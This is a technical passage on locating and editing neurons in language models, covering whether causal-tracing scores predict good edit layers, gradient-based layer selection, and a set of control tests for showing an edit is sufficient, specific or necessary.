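Even successful edits may rely on neurons with a general role. Ernst and colleagues edited 256 neurons for each of 150 concepts to steer Gemma 2 9B's writing towards that concept, and 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the edits. Those neurons probably help the model express many concepts, so they can't explain why an edit produces one concept and not another.

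### Does a high score mark the best place to edit?

It seems natural to edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they scored the feed-forward layers with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Meng and colleagues used to decide where ROME should edit. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and measured success as

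(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits were even slightly less successful for facts with higher tracing scores (a correlation of −0.13).

This result is partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing scores to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation across these, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

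An edit in one layer may override information from other layers, which would let an editor rewrite a fact in a layer that doesn't normally supply it. Causal tracing is used to find where the model carries its current answer, but an editor needs to know where a change will be most effective.

The same gap exists for integrated gradients when the edit writes something new. A high score for "Dublin" means a neuron gets much of the credit for that answer, but it doesn't show whether the neuron's value slot is a good place to write "Oslo". The gap is smaller for silencing a neuron, because the one-neuron path gives the exact effect on a given prompt. Hase and colleagues' figures don't apply here, since they tested whole layers and did not use integrated gradients.

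Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) report in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* that gradients can help to choose a layer. They first tried every layer for every fact in several datasets, and found that one fixed layer usually did nearly as well as choosing the best layer separately for each fact. With GPT-2 XL on one dataset, WikiBio, the fixed layer had an accuracy of 0.826, compared with 0.890 for the separate choices and 0.689 for causal tracing. The fixed layer had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose it using the test facts.

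To find such a layer without trying them all, Datta and colleagues use Layer Gradient Analysis, which combines gradients for the old and new answers over a set of sample edits. They report that it leads to better edits than causal tracing and an earlier gradient-based method, with less computation. This result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters much more than where tracing locates each fact. It gives only limited support to integrated gradients, because the method uses single gradients, takes the new answer into account and chooses layers instead of neurons.

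### How to test an edit

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or the best choice. It helps to separate three claims. A set of neurons is sufficient if editing it produces the intended change. It is specific if editing comparable neurons wouldn't produce that change and editing the set leaves other behaviours as they were. It is necessary if no edit can produce the change without altering those neurons.

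| Test | False conclusion it rules out | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Edit random neurons, the same number in total | These neurons are special, when any others would do | Specific |
| Edit random neurons, the same number in each layer | The scores found the right neurons, when they found only the right layers | Specific |
| Choose neurons with a cheap selector | Integrating gradients improved the edit, when a simpler score works as well | None (it tests the method) |
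| Vary the number of neurons and the strength of the edit | One selector is better, when it only had a luckier setting | Sufficient and specific |
| Use paraphrases kept out of the scoring | The behaviour changed, when only the response to one wording did | Sufficient |
| Run unrelated tasks | Only the intended behaviour changed | Specific |
| Make the reverse edit | The neurons control the behaviour, when silencing them only damages the model | Specific |
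| Choose other neurons with a second selector | The change is possible only through these neurons | Necessary |

The prompts should be divided into three groups before scoring begins: one for scoring neurons, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. If the same prompts are used to choose the settings and to run the final test, the reported result will look better than it should.

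The random controls should include at least 20 sets, since a single set could by chance include a critical neuron or consist mostly of inactive ones. If the chosen neurons were no better than random, they would beat all 20 sets only about once in 21 tries. Where possible, the random neurons should also match the chosen ones in how active they are and how much they matter for ordinary text.

A stricter control replaces the intervention with a meaningless change of the same size in the same place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for ablations in an image model. One version keeps the size of the change in every channel and alters only its sign. An editor could do the same with the change an edit makes to a feed-forward layer's output. If the meaningless version has the same effect, the result depends on the size of the change, not on what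 the neurons compute.

Activation size and gradient times activation are suitable selectors to compare with integrated gradients, and they need little compute. Each should get as many tuning attempts as integrated gradients does. The comparison should measure how much damage each selector's edit does for the same amount of intended change, because editing the same number of neurons can have a mild effect with one selector and a severe effect with another.

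A good way to run the sweep is to start with one neuron, double the number at each step, and try several strengths for each number. Where performance starts to fall, adding neurons one at a time can show whether a critical set is responsible. Once the set is small enough, a different strength for each neuron is also worth trying.

Paraphrases should differ in structure as well as wording. After an edit to the fact of a country's capital, for instance, the prompts should include a question about what the capital is, one about which country the city is the capital of, and one that requires the fact as a step towards another answer. The unrelated tasks should include mathematics or reasoning, since serious losses there may not show up in perplexity. They should also include close neighbours of the edited behaviour, such as the capitals of other countries, because those are most likely to share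 neurons with it.

The reverse edit amplifies the neurons if the original edit silenced them. This is a useful check because general damage to the model can easily make a behaviour rarer but seldom makes it more common. A failed reverse edit proves little, though, because the output may already have levelled off. Where two kinds of prompt define the behaviour, an activation of 0 may not be neutral, so it is better to start from the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two kinds and move the activation equally far in each direction.

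The last test is to exclude the edited neurons and choose a new set with a different score. If editing that set works too, the first set wasn't necessary, as when editing either of two largely different sets of rows made a model refuse harmful requests. The next step is to look for backups by scoring the remaining neurons again in the edited model, and then to silence both sets together. If the effect is much larger than the sum of the effects of silencing each set alone, the sets probably compensate for each other. Failing to find a second set doesn't prove that the first is necessary, because there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

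Suppose that silencing 40 neurons makes a model use a stereotype 60% less often on new wordings, while silencing any of 20 layer-matched random sets reduces its use by at most 5%. Accuracy in mathematics falls by one point, and performance on other tasks doesn't change. Silencing a second set of 40 different neurons reduces use of the stereotype by 58%. The first set is sufficient for the reduction and reasonably specific, but it isn't necessary, because silencing the second set has nearly the same effect. If accuracy in mathematics had fallen by 20 points, the first set would still be sufficient, but the edit would no longer be specific to the stereotype.
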